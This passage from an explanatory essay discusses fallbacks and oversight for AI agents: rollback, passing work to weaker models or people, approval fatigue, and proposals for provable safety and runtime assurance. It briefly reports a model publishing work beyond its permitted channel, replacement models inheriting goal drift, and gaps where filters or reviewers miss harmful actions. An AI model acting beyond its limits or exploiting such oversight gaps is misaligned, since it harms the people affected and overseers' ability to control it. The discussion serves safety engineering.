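Engineers can rely on rollback to undo changes inside a database, but for changes outside it they can only hope that nobody has acted on the result. In one of OpenAI's incidents, a model published work that its instructions had restricted to an internal channel. The company withdrew the work quickly, but other people had already seen and used it, and restoring an earlier version of the agent would not have changed that.

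### Passing the work to another model or a person

If the work has to continue, the operator can pass it to a less capable model. A developer can automate this by using a filter and sending flagged requests to the weaker model. A model that is bad at finding security flaws is less likely to exploit one, but it could still pursue a different objective from the accepted one. It may also make more mistakes, so the operator has to test it on the task in advance, like any other fallback.

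The two models may have learned from similar data and so share blind spots. They can also share the record of the work so far. In the trading experiment with inherited drift, several newer models continued the drift of the agent whose records they received. The shared record is a common cause of failure, like the drone's satellite receiver. The operator can reduce the risk by giving the replacement the accepted objective and a verified list of finished work instead of the full conversation. The filter remains a weak point, because a harmful request that it fails to flag never reaches the replacement.

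Passing the work to a person assumes that the person has enough time and attention. If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one, the person can review only a fifth of them.

Casper and Mindermann report that both Perplexity and Anthropic have identified "approval fatigue", in which users get so used to requests that they approve them without scrutiny. Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Microsoft proposes sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. This makes the workload manageable, but the software must recognise which actions matter, and reviewers might never see a harmful series of small actions.

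### How much can engineers prove?

The best-supported fallbacks for agents only stop the agent, refuse a request or restore old data. Optimists think engineers could prove that much more capable behaviour is safe. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) sets out a plan for this on behalf of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

In the plan, AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a precise definition of harm, and people would audit both. Other AI systems would search for a proof that a controller's probability of causing harm stays below a limit. A simple, verified program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. If the software could not verify the main controller's behaviour during operation, a backup controller would take over. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees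 in a wider range of situations. Software would also check whether incoming data still fitted the model.

Dalrymple lists delivery routing among the possible applications. If the approach worked there, the drone's fallback might be able to deliver blood to a hospital with a proven limit on the risk, instead of only landing safely.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider such "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposals speculative. Preventing faults requires a thorough understanding of how a system works, which they think engineers cannot currently have for AI. They would put conventional guards around the AI and rely on its good behaviour as little as possible. Both sides want a conservative backup and checks during operation, so they disagree mainly about how complicated a behaviour engineers can prove safe.

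The main difficulty is making the model of the world accurate. Even if the drone is proven to avoid every obstacle in the model, it could still hit a person its cameras missed. Dalrymple would begin with applications that scientists already understand and can predict in principle, which makes the plan more plausible for a power grid than for a general office assistant. The plan aims to demonstrate a learned controller in simulation, so it is not yet evidence that such a fallback can work in real use.

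The companion report from Casper and Mindermann is closer to current practice. Its principle of runtime assurance requires an agent's memory and actions to keep satisfying the properties that developers validated before deployment. Developers should save checkpoints of the agent's memory that they can restore. Monitoring should not rely on the agent's own reports, a rule that would also have helped on the A340.

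The principle is promising for an agent whose memory someone has corrupted. But the report explicitly leaves out agents that work as engineered and effectively pursue the wrong goal, as the drone's planner does. It also lists self-improving agents as a remaining gap, because their properties keep changing. The report mainly collects practices and recommendations, and says the evidence for them varies considerably.

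Bloomfield and Rushby's position has the stronger support at present, but it leaves many useful tasks without a proven fallback. Their shuttle bus suggests that redesigning the task is a partial answer. The agent that moves customer records could work on a copy while the company continues to use the originals. When it finished, ordinary software could check the copy and switch the company over in a single transaction. Until then, the operator could stop the agent at any time and keep using the old records. An agent that negotiates with customers by telephone cannot work this way, because its promises take effect as soon as the customer hears them.
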